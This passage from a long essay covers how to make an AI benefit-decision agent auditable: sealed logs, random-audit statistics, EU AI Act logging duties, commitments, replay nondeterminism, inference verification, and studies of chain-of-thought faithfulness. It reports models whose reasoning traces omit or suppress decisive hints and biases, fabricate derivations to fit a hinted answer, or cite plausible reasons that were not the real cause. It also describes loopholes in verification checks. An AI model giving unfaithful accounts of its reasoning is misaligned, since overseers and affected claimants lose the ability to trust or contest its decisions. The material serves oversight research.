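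She also needs a signed receipt with the decision. It would contain the claim number, the time, a hash of the entry and the city's promise to add the entry to the log by a certain date. After that date she can ask for an inclusion proof. If the city cannot provide one, the receipt is evidence that the city broke its promise, and the city cannot plausibly deny making the decision.

Not everyone has to check. Suppose the city leaves out 1% of its decisions, or 1,000 a year, and 300 randomly chosen people check their receipts. Each has a 99% chance of finding the entry in place, so the chance that all 300 do is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. The chance of catching at least one omission is therefore:

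1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 95%

The result depends on the share of decisions that are missing and hardly on the size of the city. If only 0.1% are missing, the same 300 checks have a 26% chance of finding one, and reaching 95% would take about 3,000 checks. If the city hides a single decision out of 100,000, the chance is 0.3%. Random checks are good at exposing a habit of leaving decisions out, but they are likely to miss a single omission, so the person affected has to check that her own decision is in the log.

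The calculation also assumes that people whose decisions were omitted are as likely to check as everyone else. The omissions might fall mainly on people who have moved away or cannot read the letter. If those people check a tenth as often as others, the 95% chance of detection drops to about 26%. An auditor could correct for this by choosing the sample and contacting people directly, but would need a list of recipients from someone other than the city, such as the print shop.

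Special hardware can make the recorder harder to bypass. A trusted execution environment is a protected part of a processor that can issue a signed statement, called an attestation, identifying the code running inside it. Bindschaedler and colleagues suggest running the gateway in one. A verifier could then check that the gateway's code matches a published version instead of trusting the city not to have switched off the recording. They leave this to future work and note that a stolen attestation key, or a route outside the protected area, would still defeat the safeguard.

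A simpler safeguard would be to make each refusal depend on its log entry. The print shop could reject any letter without a valid receipt, or the law could provide that an unlogged refusal has no effect. Either would give the city an incentive to log every refusal, just as browsers give certificate authorities an incentive to log certificates.

### Whether to log the reasoning trace

The model's reasoning is the most contested input to the log. Agent Flight Recorder leaves it out, while the 2026 consensus guidance from Singapore recommends that developers record it.

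Instability is the weakest objection to logging traces, because the log has to record only what this version of the model wrote on this occasion, even if a different version might write a different trace. Privacy is a strong objection to publishing traces, which may repeat a claimant's whole file, but a weaker objection to sealing them. The city could put a hash of the trace in the log entry and keep the text encrypted for a tribunal. A contractual ban on logging traces is harder to get around, because a city that accepts one gives up the traces before it receives its first claim.

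Bindschaedler and colleagues offer a partial substitute. Their recorder stores hashes of the documents that the agent retrieved, so an investigator can establish that the model was given a particular payslip. Structured fields are also easier to search than free text. In one simulated incident, a text search of a plain log for a certain safety check returned 79 matches, only one of them correct, while a search by field returned only the correct one. The researchers planted the failure and wrote the queries themselves, and the plain log was not a reasoning trace, so the result only indirectly supports leaving traces out.

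Traces are worth keeping because nobody can recover them later if they are discarded. In the rejected draft example, the trace might be the only place where the agent mentioned that the €900 was back pay. A trace may not reveal the real grounds for a decision, but a tribunal can at least ask the city to explain a discrepancy between the trace and the letter.

What an operator can log also depends on what the model's provider releases. When OpenAI launched its first reasoning model, o1, in September 2024, its API returned no reasoning text. In 2025 OpenAI began to provide summaries, and Anthropic moved from full traces with Claude 3.7 Sonnet to summaries with Claude 4. DeepSeek returned the full trace of its R1 model and also published the weights, so an operator running R1 on its own servers could record all of it. Providers can change these terms with each new model, so an entry should state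 whether it contains a full trace, a summary or neither. A summary needs particular care because the model that made the decision may not have written it. Anthropic, for example, used a second model to write its summaries.

### How staff respond to record-keeping

People supply many of the inputs and approvals in a decision log, and they may not want to. Chappidi and colleagues use "accountability capture" to mean both how organisations rearrange their work to produce the records that accountability requires and the side effects of doing so. To look for these effects, they recruited 400 professionals with software experience through Prolific, a website that pays research participants. From this group, they invited those who reported working with or managing algorithmic systems, until they had 100 complete responses from 21 countries.

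Of the 100 respondents, 87 said that their organisation recorded information about its system automatically, and 47 said that some record-keeping was still manual. Twenty-three had seen employees push back against record-keeping or try to evade it. One respondent described colleagues who changed large amounts of data to meet their performance targets, then changed it back after the audit.

The sample was not random, most participants had five years' experience or less, and the answers were self-reported, so the 23 should not be read as a rate for city governments. Some of the reactions were favourable. Of the 58 respondents who said that record-keeping had changed their organisation, 50 considered the change positive.

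The story of the temporary changes is a single anecdote, but sealing only partly solves the problem it describes. The hashes would expose changes to sealed entries, but if staff altered a database the agent reads, the log would accurately record false inputs. To catch this in the city's case, the register would need its own tamper-evident history, or an auditor would have to compare the logged income with the original payslips.

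### What European law requires

The EU AI Act's logging duties do not yet apply to the city. An amending regulation of 8 July 2026, part of the Digital Omnibus package, postponed them to the dates given earlier, in December 2027 and August 2028. The original dates, which many compliance guides still list, were 2 August 2026 for the uses in Annex III and 2 August 2027 for the products in Annex I.

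Article 12 requires a high-risk system to be able to record events relevant to identifying risks and substantial modifications, to the provider's monitoring after the system goes on the market, and to monitoring by the organisation that uses it. The article lists specific minimum contents only for certain systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other biometric data. Their logs must include, among other things, the time of each use and the people who verified the result. Article 12 has no comparable list for a benefit agent, so it does not expressly require a field for human approval.

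Article 19 requires the provider, the organisation that develops the system or puts its name on it, to keep the logs it controls. Article 26(6) places the same duty on the deployer, the organisation that uses the system. A city that builds its own agent may be both. Each must keep the logs for a period appropriate to the system's purpose and for at least six months, unless other law, especially data protection law, provides otherwise. Six months could be too short for the claimant if her appeal takes eight months. The city's lawyers would have to decide whether "appropriate" means keeping the entry until the time for appeals has passed.

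None of these articles makes the logs public. Under Article 21, an authority can get access to them by making a reasoned request to the provider. Article 86 gives people affected by certain high-risk decisions a right to an explanation from the deployer, but not a right to read the log. The Act does not require hash chains or any other cryptographic sealing, so an operator could comply with an ordinary private log.

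The technical standards that should fill in the details are still drafts. ISO, the international standards body, says ISO/IEC 24970 describes common capabilities, requirements and a supporting information model for logging events in AI systems. *Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026) reported in June that the ISO standard had reached the final-draft stage and that its European counterpart, prEN 18229-1, had gone out for public comment. In September, Zhao and colleagues found the ISO standard still at that stage and the European one still awaiting approval.

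## Proving which model and rule produced a decision

Entry 48,213 lists benefit agent 3.2 and rule 7, but the city may have been running something else. *Accountable Algorithms* (Kroll, Huey and colleagues, 2016) describes such a mismatch in voting software. Many American jurisdictions allow only certified versions, but polling places have often run newer, uncertified ones because of pressure for bug fixes or new functions.

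Language models have the same problem. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites a test of companies that host the open model Kimi K2. Some reached only 61% to 72% similarity with the reference version on a coarse measure of how the model calls tools. The paper also cites a bug at Anthropic that went unnoticed for weeks. It kept the company's models from choosing the most likely words, and some answers to English prompts contained Thai or Chinese characters. A hash of the weights would still have matched, because the fault was in the software that picks the words.

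### Why disclosure falls short

Kroll and colleagues argue that disclosing source code is often neither necessary nor sufficient for accountability. It is insufficient partly because code is hard to read, even for experts, and because tests cover only the inputs that somebody thought to try. Reading the code reveals even less with machine learning, because the code contains the method of learning, while the rule that decides cases comes from the data. And a claimant who has read and understood every line still can't tell whether the city ran that code on her claim.

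Disclosure is often unnecessary because an operator can prove some facts about a rule without revealing it. The facts that Kroll and colleagues care about most make up what they call procedural regularity, which has four parts:

- The same rule decided every case.
- The operator fixed and recorded the rule before it knew whom the rule would affect.
- Each decision can be reproduced from the rule and the inputs.
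- No interested party controlled any random input.

Kroll and colleagues derive this standard, procedural regularity, from the American principle of due process, under which rules must apply generally and not single out individuals. The standard is modest. A city that refused every claim would meet all four conditions, and Kroll and colleagues say that procedural regularity does not make a policy good.

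### The visa lottery

Their main example is the Diversity Visa Lottery, through which the US State Department grants 50,000 permanent-resident visas a year. The department groups applicants by country of birth and puts each group in random order. A formula sets the number of places for each country, and the department takes that many applicants from the top of that country's list and screens them for eligibility.

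Some applicants suspect that the department favours certain people. Winners can suffer for this, since others may take a win as evidence that they secretly work for the United States. In the 2012 lottery, the department also first announced wrong results because of programming errors and lax management.

Publishing the code would not settle these suspicions. The program appears to take its random numbers from the computer's operating system, so a second run produces different winners. Nobody could tell whether the announced list came from the first run or from the twentieth, after an official had rejected the first 19 lists. Publishing the applications would expose the applicants. The department could publish record numbers instead of names, but then an official could assign a winning number to a friend after the draw.

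In a redesign proposed by Kroll and colleagues, the department publishes commitments to its software and to all the applications well before the draw. A commitment is a hash of the data combined with a secret random value, and it fixes the data without revealing them. The program calculates every random number it needs from a seed, a short random value, so the same seed always gives the same order. To keep anyone from choosing a convenient seed, the department makes it by combining a value it committed to in advance with values drawn at a public ceremony, and possibly with data from the applications.

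Finally, the department publishes a zero-knowledge proof that the committed software, run on the committed applications, produces the announced winners. This kind of cryptographic proof shows that a statement is true without revealing anything else, so a losing applicant could check it without seeing anyone else's application.

An official who could reorder the applications after learning the seed could still pick the winners, so the order has to be fixed too. The department could also add invented applicants and give their places to whomever it liked, which Kroll and colleagues admit is hard to rule out. This is the reverse of the completeness problem with the city's log, which might be missing records rather than containing extra ones.

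### A commitment at work

The same tool can bind the city to its rule. Suppose the income limit is public but the city keeps its instructions to the agent secret. One instruction covers one-off payments, such as the €900 of back pay on the claimant's payslip. Counting the payment in full, spreading it over 12 months or ignoring it would give a monthly income of €2,610, €2,385 or €2,310, and only the first is above the €2,400 limit. The claimant suspects that the city chose the full-count rule after she appealed.

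On 1 January the city publishes this value in a newspaper:

commitment = SHA-256(instructions, r)

Here r is a random 32-byte number that the city keeps secret. Without r, anyone who could guess the wording of the three versions could hash each one and see which hash matched. Including r prevents this because it has far too many possible values to try.

The agent refuses claim 48,213 on 14 April. When the case reaches a tribunal, the city hands over the instructions and r. The tribunal computes the hash and compares it with the one printed in the newspaper. If the two match, the city had exactly this text on 1 January, before the refusal, and the claimant's suspicion is wrong.

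The city could cheat by publishing three commitments on 1 January, one for each version, and opening whichever suited it. Putting the commitment in every log entry prevents this, because readers can check that all the year's decisions refer to the same one. The city could also refuse to open the commitment, or say it had lost r. Kroll and colleagues suggest that an overseer might then assume the worst about the missing file, as an American court may when a party has deliberately let electronic evidence disappear.

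A match does not make the instruction lawful. Kroll's talk *Accountable Algorithms* notes that laws are often ambiguous because nobody could agree on a precise meaning, and that people settle the meaning later, in disputes. Whether back pay counts as income may be such a question.

The match also does not show that the computer used these instructions on 14 April, because the city could have committed to one text and run another. In Kroll and colleagues' scheme, the operator rules this out by committing to the rule, the inputs and the outcome, and giving a zero-knowledge proof that applying the rule to the inputs produces the outcome. That is realistic for a short program that compares an income with a limit. Such proofs are extremely slow for a language model, so in practice an auditor would try to replay the decision.

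### Why a replay may not match

An ordinary program gives the same result every time it runs on the same inputs, but a language model usually doesn't, because it calculates a score for each possible next token and the software then picks one partly at random. The operator can handle this source of variation by recording the seed, as in the lottery, or by setting the "temperature" to zero, which makes the software always pick the highest-scoring token.

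Even at temperature zero, a model can give different answers to the same question. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so the order of additions affects the result. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (from the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, September 2025) gives an extreme example in which adding 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracting 10²⁰ gives 0, while subtracting 10²⁰ from itself and then adding 0.1 gives 0.1. A server processes several users' requests together in a batch, and the batch size affects how the chip splits up its sums. The exact scores for claim 48,213 would therefore depend on how busy the server was at 10:32.

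To measure the effect, Thinking Machines Lab asked a model with 235 billion parameters to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 runs were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the next token, 992 runs began to give Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City", and later differences split the answers further. The company then rewrote the low-level routines so that the order of additions no longer depended on the batch size, and all 1,000 answers came out the same.

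This makes the model slower. In a test with a smaller model on one graphics chip, 1,000 short answers took 26 seconds with the standard software and 42 with the best deterministic version. An extra 60% of computing time would hardly matter to a city with 100,000 claims a year. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes how SGLang, a widely used program for running models, adopted the approach. But the guarantee holds only for the same hardware and software versions, so the city would have to record both and keep a matching machine until the last appeal ended.

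Most of the variation in the Feynman test was harmless, since Queens is in New York City. In a benefit decision, variation would matter when the model was close to a tie, for instance over whether to count the back pay. If ten replays of claim 48,213 gave six refusals and four approvals, the tribunal would learn that the outcome depended partly on chance, which is more important than the version number.

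A matching replay can be weak evidence of which version made the decision. Version 3.1 would probably also refuse a household whose recorded income is 8.75% over the limit, so a matching one-word outcome hardly distinguishes 3.1 from 3.2. A match over several hundred tokens of text is much stronger evidence.

A replay also needs the data the agent originally received from other systems. If the register has added a newborn child since April, a live replay will work from a household of four, so the log must contain the register's original reply for the auditor to feed to the agent. Seyedkazemi Ardebili tested replay in NovaFabric with stored answers in place of the live model. None of the ten scenarios called a live model, but only two of ten workloads that used tools ran to the end, because the system did not yet substitute stored replies from the tools. Replaying the model's stored answers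 can show how the surrounding software handled them, but not whether the model would give them again.

If the city rents its model from a provider, the provider may change the weights without notice or retire the model before the appeal. After that, the city can only replay stored answers, whatever its log contains.

### Checking within a tolerance

It may be enough for an auditor to check that the calculations match to within rounding error, because a different model or prompt usually changes them much more.

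*TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025) applies this idea to activations, the intermediate numbers a model calculates on the way to each token. Large activations survive rounding better than small ones, so the operator records the 128 largest values in the model's last layer once every 32 tokens, compressed into 258 bytes. A checker with the same weights later runs the whole text through the model in one pass, which is much faster than generating it token by token, and compares the values.

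In the tests, honest runs produced far fewer mismatches than dishonest ones. When the operator and the checker used the same model on different chips or with different software, at most 28 of the 128 values failed to match, below the limit of 38 that Ong and colleagues set. With a different model, at least 125 values failed. When the researchers added hidden instructions to the prompt, including one to avoid talking about homelessness and poverty, at least 67 values failed in every case.

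If the city's agent wrote 640 tokens per claim (an invented figure), these fingerprints would take up about 516 megabytes a year, roughly ten times as much as the sealed log. An auditor could check just a sample of them. *INTELLECT-2* (2025) describes a project that used TOPLOC while training a model on many untrusted computers. Checking the text was up to 100 times faster than generating it. The project could also check a random sample, because the computers' owners did not know which answers would be checked and lost their reward if an answer failed.

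Ong and colleagues concede that slight changes to a prompt or a model are much harder to detect. That is a serious limitation for the benefit claim, because changing "ignore back pay" to "include back pay" replaces only one word in the agent's instructions. Fingerprints of activations also show only that the promised model can process the text, not that it wrote it. An operator could write the text with a cheap model, then run it through the promised model and record valid fingerprints.

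Karvonen and colleagues close this loophole by checking the choice of tokens. In the sampling method they study, the software adds a random number to each token's score and picks the token with the highest total. If the checker has the seed, it can recreate the same random numbers and calculate, for each token in the log:

gap = total for the token the checker would pick − total for the token in the log

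The gap is zero when the two tokens are the same, which was true of more than 98% of tokens in honest runs. If the checker's total is 5.31 for "approved" and 5.29 for "refused" (invented values), and the log has "refused", rounding could easily explain the gap of 0.02, but it could not explain a gap of 3. The drawback for the claimant is that the check would accept the refusal even though the checker's own run would have approved her claim. A tolerance that allows for rounding has to accept either outcome when their totals are nearly tied.

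The tests covered three models with 8 to 30 billion parameters. To save money, some hosts store a model's weights less precisely, using 4 bits each instead of the usual 16. The token check distinguished these runs from honest ones almost perfectly within 300 tokens. Compressing the model's working memory, a subtler way to save money, typically took 1,000 to 5,000 tokens to detect. A second version of the method, which compares compressed activations, needed only two tokens to detect the 4-bit weights, but it has the same loophole as TOPLOC. For one of the models, the basic token check could not reliably detect the smallest changes when the honest runs came from several kinds of chip.

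By these figures, the check is more useful to an auditor than to a claimant. If the city had used 4-bit weights all year, a few hundred tokens from any of its decisions would probably reveal it. To detect subtler changes, the auditor has to pool text from many claims, and the result then applies only to the pool as a whole, so it would not show which model handled claim 48,213. The check also requires every token the model wrote, including the reasoning trace. A city that discards the traces, as Agent Flight Recorder prefers, loses most of this evidence.

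### Attested hardware and proofs of inference

Two other methods would give evidence about a single decision without giving the checker the model's weights. One is to run the model inside a trusted execution environment, the protected part of a processor described earlier for the gateway. The other is to produce a zero-knowledge proof covering the model's whole calculation.

| | Attested hardware | Zero-knowledge proof |
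|---|---|---|
| What it shows | A genuine chip loaded code and weights with these hashes | The committed model, given the committed input, produces this output |
| Whom one must trust | The chip's maker, and whoever has physical access to the chip | No person or company, if the mathematics and the proof software are sound |
| Speed | Close to that of a normal run | Minutes per token in the published figures below |

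Attested hardware is the practical choice today, but it requires considerable trust. The signing key sits inside a machine that the city or its cloud provider controls, and anyone who extracts the key can sign false statements. Researchers extracted such keys from Intel processors in 2018, in an attack called Foreshadow. An attestation also identifies the software without showing that it works correctly. During Anthropic's sampling bug, attested hardware would have produced valid attestations for the faulty code, though investigators could have used them afterwards to work out which answers the bug affected.

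Zero-knowledge proofs avoid the need to trust the chip maker, but they are very slow. Karvonen and colleagues report that the zkTorch system took about 2,646 seconds per token for a model with 7 billion parameters. They also report that another system, zkLLM, took 986 seconds for the commitments and 803 for the proof, for a model with 13 billion parameters. Ong and colleagues give the same two numbers for zkLLM, but as the times to make the proof and to check it. zkLLM's developers claimed a proof in under 15 minutes, which fits the first reading. These figures come from work published in 2024 and 2025, and both models are far smaller than the one in the Feynman test.

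At these speeds, proving one 640-token claim would take about six to 20 days, and proving all 100,000 claims would take one machine well over a thousand years. If only a few hundred claimants a year went to a tribunal, the city would need to prove only those decisions, and 20 days is short compared with an eight-month appeal.

However, the proof covers a slightly different calculation from the one the agent ran, because proof systems usually translate the model into a form of arithmetic that standard software for running models does not use. Ong and colleagues note that the translation also makes the model somewhat worse. A translated model run for a proof in September might therefore produce different text from what the agent wrote in April. To avoid this, the city would have to use the translated model for all its claims from the start and accept the loss of quality.

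### What published weights add

Publishing a model's weights helps with several of the checks above, though supporters of open models sometimes present it as a way of explaining decisions. Karvonen and colleagues point out that outsiders cannot use their method on a model whose weights are secret, so a city that rents a closed model has to rely on the provider to check itself. With open weights, a university could do the check. It would first hash the published file and compare the result with the hash in entry 48,213. It would also need the agent's instructions, the settings, the seed and the register's reply, because the weights contain none of these.

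Open weights also let an auditor rerun the claim with an income of €2,390, then €2,410, then a different postcode. If the outcome changed at €2,400 but never with the postcode, that would be good evidence that income decided this case. The auditor would learn little about other households, though. Kroll and colleagues warn that testing reveals almost nothing about untested inputs, even ones very similar to those tested. Surprising results are also hard to interpret. If the agent refused one household and approved a nearly identical one, the cause might be a special case somebody built in, a boundary between two categories, or a rule that is very sensitive to small changes.

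Publishing a model's parameters does not by itself explain its decisions. Nobody can find the reason for a decision by reading billions of numbers, and looking through 7 billion parameters at one a second would take more than 220 years. Researchers are developing ways to find meaningful structure in the parameters, and publication gives them the material to work on.

The city could also use the language model only to copy the figures from the payslips, and have a short, ordinary program average them and compare the result with the limit. An auditor could replay that program exactly on any computer. Its rule would be short enough to publish or to prove in the way Kroll and colleagues describe, and "income above the limit" would be the condition the program actually tested. The language model could still misread a payslip or fail to flag the €900 as back pay, but a person could catch either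 error by looking at the payslip.

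## Whether the written rationale matches the process behind the decision

A replay cannot show whether the income affected the refusal of claim 48,213. The same model writes both the decision and the reason, and it can write a sensible reason for a decision that depended on something else.

### What the log might store as a reason

The city could store the reasoning trace, a summary of the trace, or an explanation that it asks a model to write after the decision. Only the trace can affect the decision, because the model writes the trace first and each token depends on the text before it. A summary also comes after the decision, and it may leave out a sentence that a tribunal needs.

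An explanation written afterwards may describe how someone could reach the decision rather than how the model reached it. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) recounts an experiment in which Lindsey and co-authors traced the internal calculations of the model Claude 3.5 Haiku as it solved problems like 36 + 59. The model combined something like a memorised table of approximate sums with a more exact calculation. But when the researchers asked how it had got the answer, it described the method taught in schools, adding the digits and carrying the one.

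Explanations of refusals can go wrong in the same way. *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives* (2026) tested language models that explain a decision to the person concerned, using a numerical breakdown of which facts counted for and against them. In credit decisions, the models often presented the lack of a checking account as a drawback when the breakdown showed it had counted in the applicant's favour. Some models made up a reason when nothing in the material seemed to support a negative decision. They did so in 20 of 38 cases when the researchers withheld protected attributes (personal characteristics covered by discrimination law) and in six of 38 when they included them. A city that decides first and has a model write the letter later would run the same risk.

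### Faithful and plausible explanations

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) distinguish plausible explanations, which convince the reader, from faithful ones, which describe the process that led to the decision. "Income above the limit" is a plausible reason for refusing a household with €2,610 a month, whatever caused the refusal. The claimant can judge plausibility from the letter, but she needs evidence about the model to judge faithfulness.

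Barez and colleagues call an explanation faithful if it identifies all the causally important factors and correctly describes how they relate to one another in guiding the decision. This mainly requires that the stated steps matter to the outcome and that no important factor is missing. An investigator can test a step in the trace by replacing it with its opposite, such as changing "the income is above the limit" to "the income is below the limit", and letting the model continue from there. If the model still refuses the claim, the step probably did not affect the decision.

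The paper lists four necessary conditions, which are causal relevance, causal dependence, completeness and soundness (good logic), but it also says that soundness is not a strict requirement, since a model can reason badly. Treating soundness as optional suits the benefit case better, because a trace that faithfully shows the agent's mistake with the back pay gives the claimant her best argument on appeal.

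*A Removal Based Approach to Improve LLM Faithfulness at Test-Time* (2026) uses "unsound" differently, to describe an explanation that cites factors that did not influence the answer. It calls an explanation "incomplete" if it omits factors that did. If both the income and the postcode contributed to the refusal of claim 48,213, the reason "income above the limit" is incomplete. If only the postcode contributed, the reason is both incomplete and unsound.

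Neither demand requires the model to write down every calculation. Barez and colleagues accept that a trace can simplify the process if it keeps the parts that matter, but they object that researchers rely on traces without checking them. They had a language model classify 1,000 recent papers about chain of thought, and it classified 217 as using traces as an account of how a model reached its answers. An earlier version of the paper, *Cot Is Not Explainability* (2025), reported 244, so the count depends somewhat on the method of classification.

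### Hint experiments

Researchers usually don't know what caused a model's answer, so they introduce a cause and check whether the trace mentions it. According to Barez and colleagues, Turpin and co-authors did this in 2023 by arranging multiple-choice questions so that the correct option always appeared in the same position. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 often went on to pick that position when it was wrong. Accuracy fell by as much as 36%, and the explanations never mentioned the pattern. The same study also used questions about people from different social groups. According to *Explanation Fairness in Large Language Models* (2026), the models frequently justified stereotyped answers to these questions without mentioning the feature that had triggered the stereotype.

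In 2025, Chen and co-authors put hints in the prompts of reasoning models, which are trained to write long traces, and checked how often the traces mentioned the hints that the models followed. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's traces mentioned them about 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1's 39%.

Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, repeated the experiment with 12 models whose weights are public. It works as follows:

1. The model answers a multiple-choice question with four options, and the researcher saves its answer and trace.
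2. The model gets the same question with a hint that points to a wrong option, which the researcher has picked at random.
3. The hint counts as influential if the model switches to the option it points to.
4. In those cases, a second language model reads the trace and judges whether it presents the answer as depending on the hint.

The result is a simple fraction:

faithfulness rate = influenced answers whose trace acknowledges the hint ÷ all influenced answers

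Suppose a model picks option B on a chemistry question. A researcher then adds that a Stanford professor believes the answer is C, and the model picks C. If the reasoning trace gives only a chemical argument for C and doesn't mention the professor, it counts as unfaithful.

Young used 498 questions and six types of hint, for a total of 41,832 runs. The sixth type, which reordered the options instead of adding text, rarely changed an answer, and the judging model did not score it. The other five gave these results:

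| What the hint tells the model | Influenced answers | Trace acknowledges the hint |
|---|---|---|
| It chose this option in an earlier conversation | 650 | 35.5% |
| A Stanford professor believes this is the answer | 2,034 | 53.9% |
| Tags attached to the question contain this answer | 1,531 | 69.9% |
| The automatic grading system expects this answer | 2,829 | 77.7% |
| Someone got this answer from the key without permission | 3,232 | 79.4% |

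The overall rate was 69.7%. Rates ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and model size explained almost none of the variation.

These percentages depend heavily on the judging method. Young also tried searching for keywords first and using a panel of three models for the unclear cases. This gave an overall rate of 82.6%, and a rate of 97.3% instead of 53.9% for the professor hint. A trace that contains "the professor says C, but let me check" passes a keyword search even if the rest of it obscures how much the answer depended on the professor.

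DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% in this study and 39% in the earlier one. Young suggests that the new hints were more explicit, the judging was more generous and the model may have changed in between. The third step is also open to error because Young ran each version of a question only once, so a model that switched to the hinted option by chance would count as influenced. The experiments are good evidence that traces often omit a decisive factor, but a city cannot use them to estimate how often its own agent's traces do so.

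A trace can also contain false work. Barez and colleagues describe another experiment by Lindsey and co-authors, who gave a model a trigonometry problem and the hint that the answer was 4. The model wrote a multi-step derivation in which an intermediate value of 0.8 led to 4. Analysis of its internal calculations indicated that it had started from the hint and chosen 0.8 to fit.

Young compared the traces with the final answers that a user would see. Keywords connected with the hint appeared in about 87.5% of the traces but only about 28.6% of the answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, the figures were 93.0% and 0.0%. Young concludes that models "systematically suppress" acknowledgement of the hint. Brevity may explain part of the gap, since a short answer to a multiple-choice question has little room to explain how the model reached it. But a logged reason such as "income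 above the limit" is also short, so a log that keeps only that sentence probably loses most of whatever the trace contained about other influences.

If a provider releases only a summary of the trace, researchers running a hint experiment can't tell whether a missing factor was left out of the trace itself or only out of the summary.

### Factors that traces omit in decisions about people

A benefit claim contains the claimant's name, address and style of writing, though not a planted opinion from a professor. Studies of hiring and lending have tested whether personal details like these change decisions without appearing in the reasoning trace.

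In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) gave models CVs that differed only in details suggesting the candidate's race or gender. Every prompt told the model not to discriminate. With simple prompts, the models treated the candidates almost equally. Adding a real company's name, location and a description of its culture produced a racial gap of 6 to 9 percentage points in interview rates for GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash. The gap disappeared when the models had to write out their reasoning before deciding, then returned when the prompt told them to accept only the top 10% of candidates. The gaps consistently favoured Black over white candidates and women over men, and reached 12 points in some settings.

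In one setting that Karvonen and Marks examined, Claude 4 Sonnet wrote a full reasoning trace and invited Black and female candidates 10 to 11 points more often. For 63 CVs, the decision changed with the candidate's apparent race or gender, yet none of the traces mentioned either as a factor. Some of these decisions may have changed by chance, but chance would not produce a gap of that size in one direction. In open models, the gap mostly vanished when the researchers neutralised the internal signals associated with race and gender, which is further evidence that these signals caused it.

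That study tested factors the researchers already suspected. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026) automates the search for factors to test. A language model reads a few sample applications and suggests details that might matter, such as fluency in Spanish. It then writes two versions of each application, one with the detail and one without, and the model under test decides on both. If the detail has no effect, then among the pairs that receive different decisions, each version should be favoured about equally often. The paper reports a factor as unmentioned if the split is too uneven to be chance and the factor is cited as a reason in no more than 30% of the differing decisions.

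One study tested seven models on hiring, loans and university admissions. The factors it reported shifted acceptance rates by 1.5 to 6 percentage points. Two versions of one loan application differed only in a sentence about the applicant's religion. Claude Sonnet 4 refused one version, giving a high debt-to-income ratio as the reason, and approved the other on the grounds that the applicant's creditworthiness outweighed the same ratio. Over 2,500 applications, it approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often. It cited religion in 12.4% of the decisions that flipped.

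The findings about language are especially relevant to a benefit office. Two versions of Google's Gemma 3 approved formally written loan applications 3.3 and 4.4 percentage points more often than informal ones. They also favoured applicants who appeared proficient in English. If 20,000 of the city's claimants (an invented figure) wrote informally and its agent had a 4.4-point bias, about 880 of them would lose a benefit they would have received by stating the same facts formally, and their letters would give income as the reason.

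Arcuschin and colleagues checked their method by planting biases in a model. The method found 34 of the 40 biases they had told the model to hide and correctly excluded all 40 they had told it to state openly. It can't find a factor unless a person or a model suggests it. Rewriting an application may also change more than the intended detail, and the researchers discarded 42% of the suggested factors for that reason. They use "bias" for any systematic effect, so a person still has to decide whether a given effect is unfair.

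A factor's presence in a trace does not reliably show whether it influenced the decision either. xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast often wrote about applicants' likely ethnicity, and in loan cases it added that this was "irrelevant to financial underwriting". The method counts such a disclaimer as a mention and drops the factor, even though the factor can still influence the decision.

### Which parts of a trace affect the answer

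In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) studied when a model's answer becomes fixed. They stopped traces at various points and tried to predict the final answer in three ways. They trained a probe, a small program, to predict it from the model's internal activations, made the model answer immediately, and had another language model read the unfinished text. If the probe can predict the answer long before a reader can, the model is still writing as though the question were open after its answer has become predictable from its activations.

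Their measure compares how fast the probe's accuracy and the reader's accuracy rise through the trace, and is near zero when they rise together. DeepSeek-R1 scored 0.417 on MMLU, a set of exam questions that mostly require recall, and 0.012 on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. It therefore wrote a lot of text after its answer was predictable on the easy questions, but very little on the hard ones. The contrast was weaker for GPT-OSS-120B, which scored 0.435 on MMLU and 0.227 on GPQA-Diamond.

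Comparing €2,610 with €2,400 is easy, so the agent may well have been going to refuse before it wrote the comparison down. That would not make "income above the limit" false, because the income could have determined the answer from the start. The timing would show only that writing the comparison down did not produce the refusal.

Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, measured the effect of single steps. They cut a trace just before a step, let the model finish it 50 times and counted how often it reached its original answer. They then did the same with the trace cut just after the step. The difference is the step's "advantage":

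advantage = share of reruns with the same answer after the step − share before the step

In one geometry problem, two steps in the model's reasoning looked almost the same, since both mentioned a possible error and the need to check. One had no effect on the chance of reaching the final answer, while the other uncovered a wrong sign and raised that chance from about 52% to about 94%.

Du and colleagues call a step consequential if it changes the chance by more than 10 percentage points. When Qwen3-1.7B, a small model, solved maths problems with its longer reasoning mode switched off, only 1.8% of its steps were consequential. Language models that read the traces were poor at identifying these steps, and the best scored about a ninth of the maximum that measurement noise allowed. Models trained for the task did much better on traces that ended in a wrong answer but remained poor on those that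 ended in a right one. A tribunal that reads an agent's trace would probably also struggle to tell which sentence tipped the decision.

Measured by the same method, 58% of the model's responses to 100 moral dilemmas contained at least one consequential step, compared with 15% when the prompt included a hint about the answer. In most cases the hint had fixed the answer before the reasoning began, and a trace that mentioned the hint could still consist entirely of steps that did not affect the answer.

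A step with no advantage may still be necessary. Du and colleagues give the example of a logic problem that a strong model solves from any starting point. A step that solves part of the problem doesn't raise the chance of success, because the model would write an equivalent step in every rerun. The same could be true of "€2,610 is more than €2,400" in the agent's trace, so an advantage of zero doesn't show that the income was irrelevant to the refusal.

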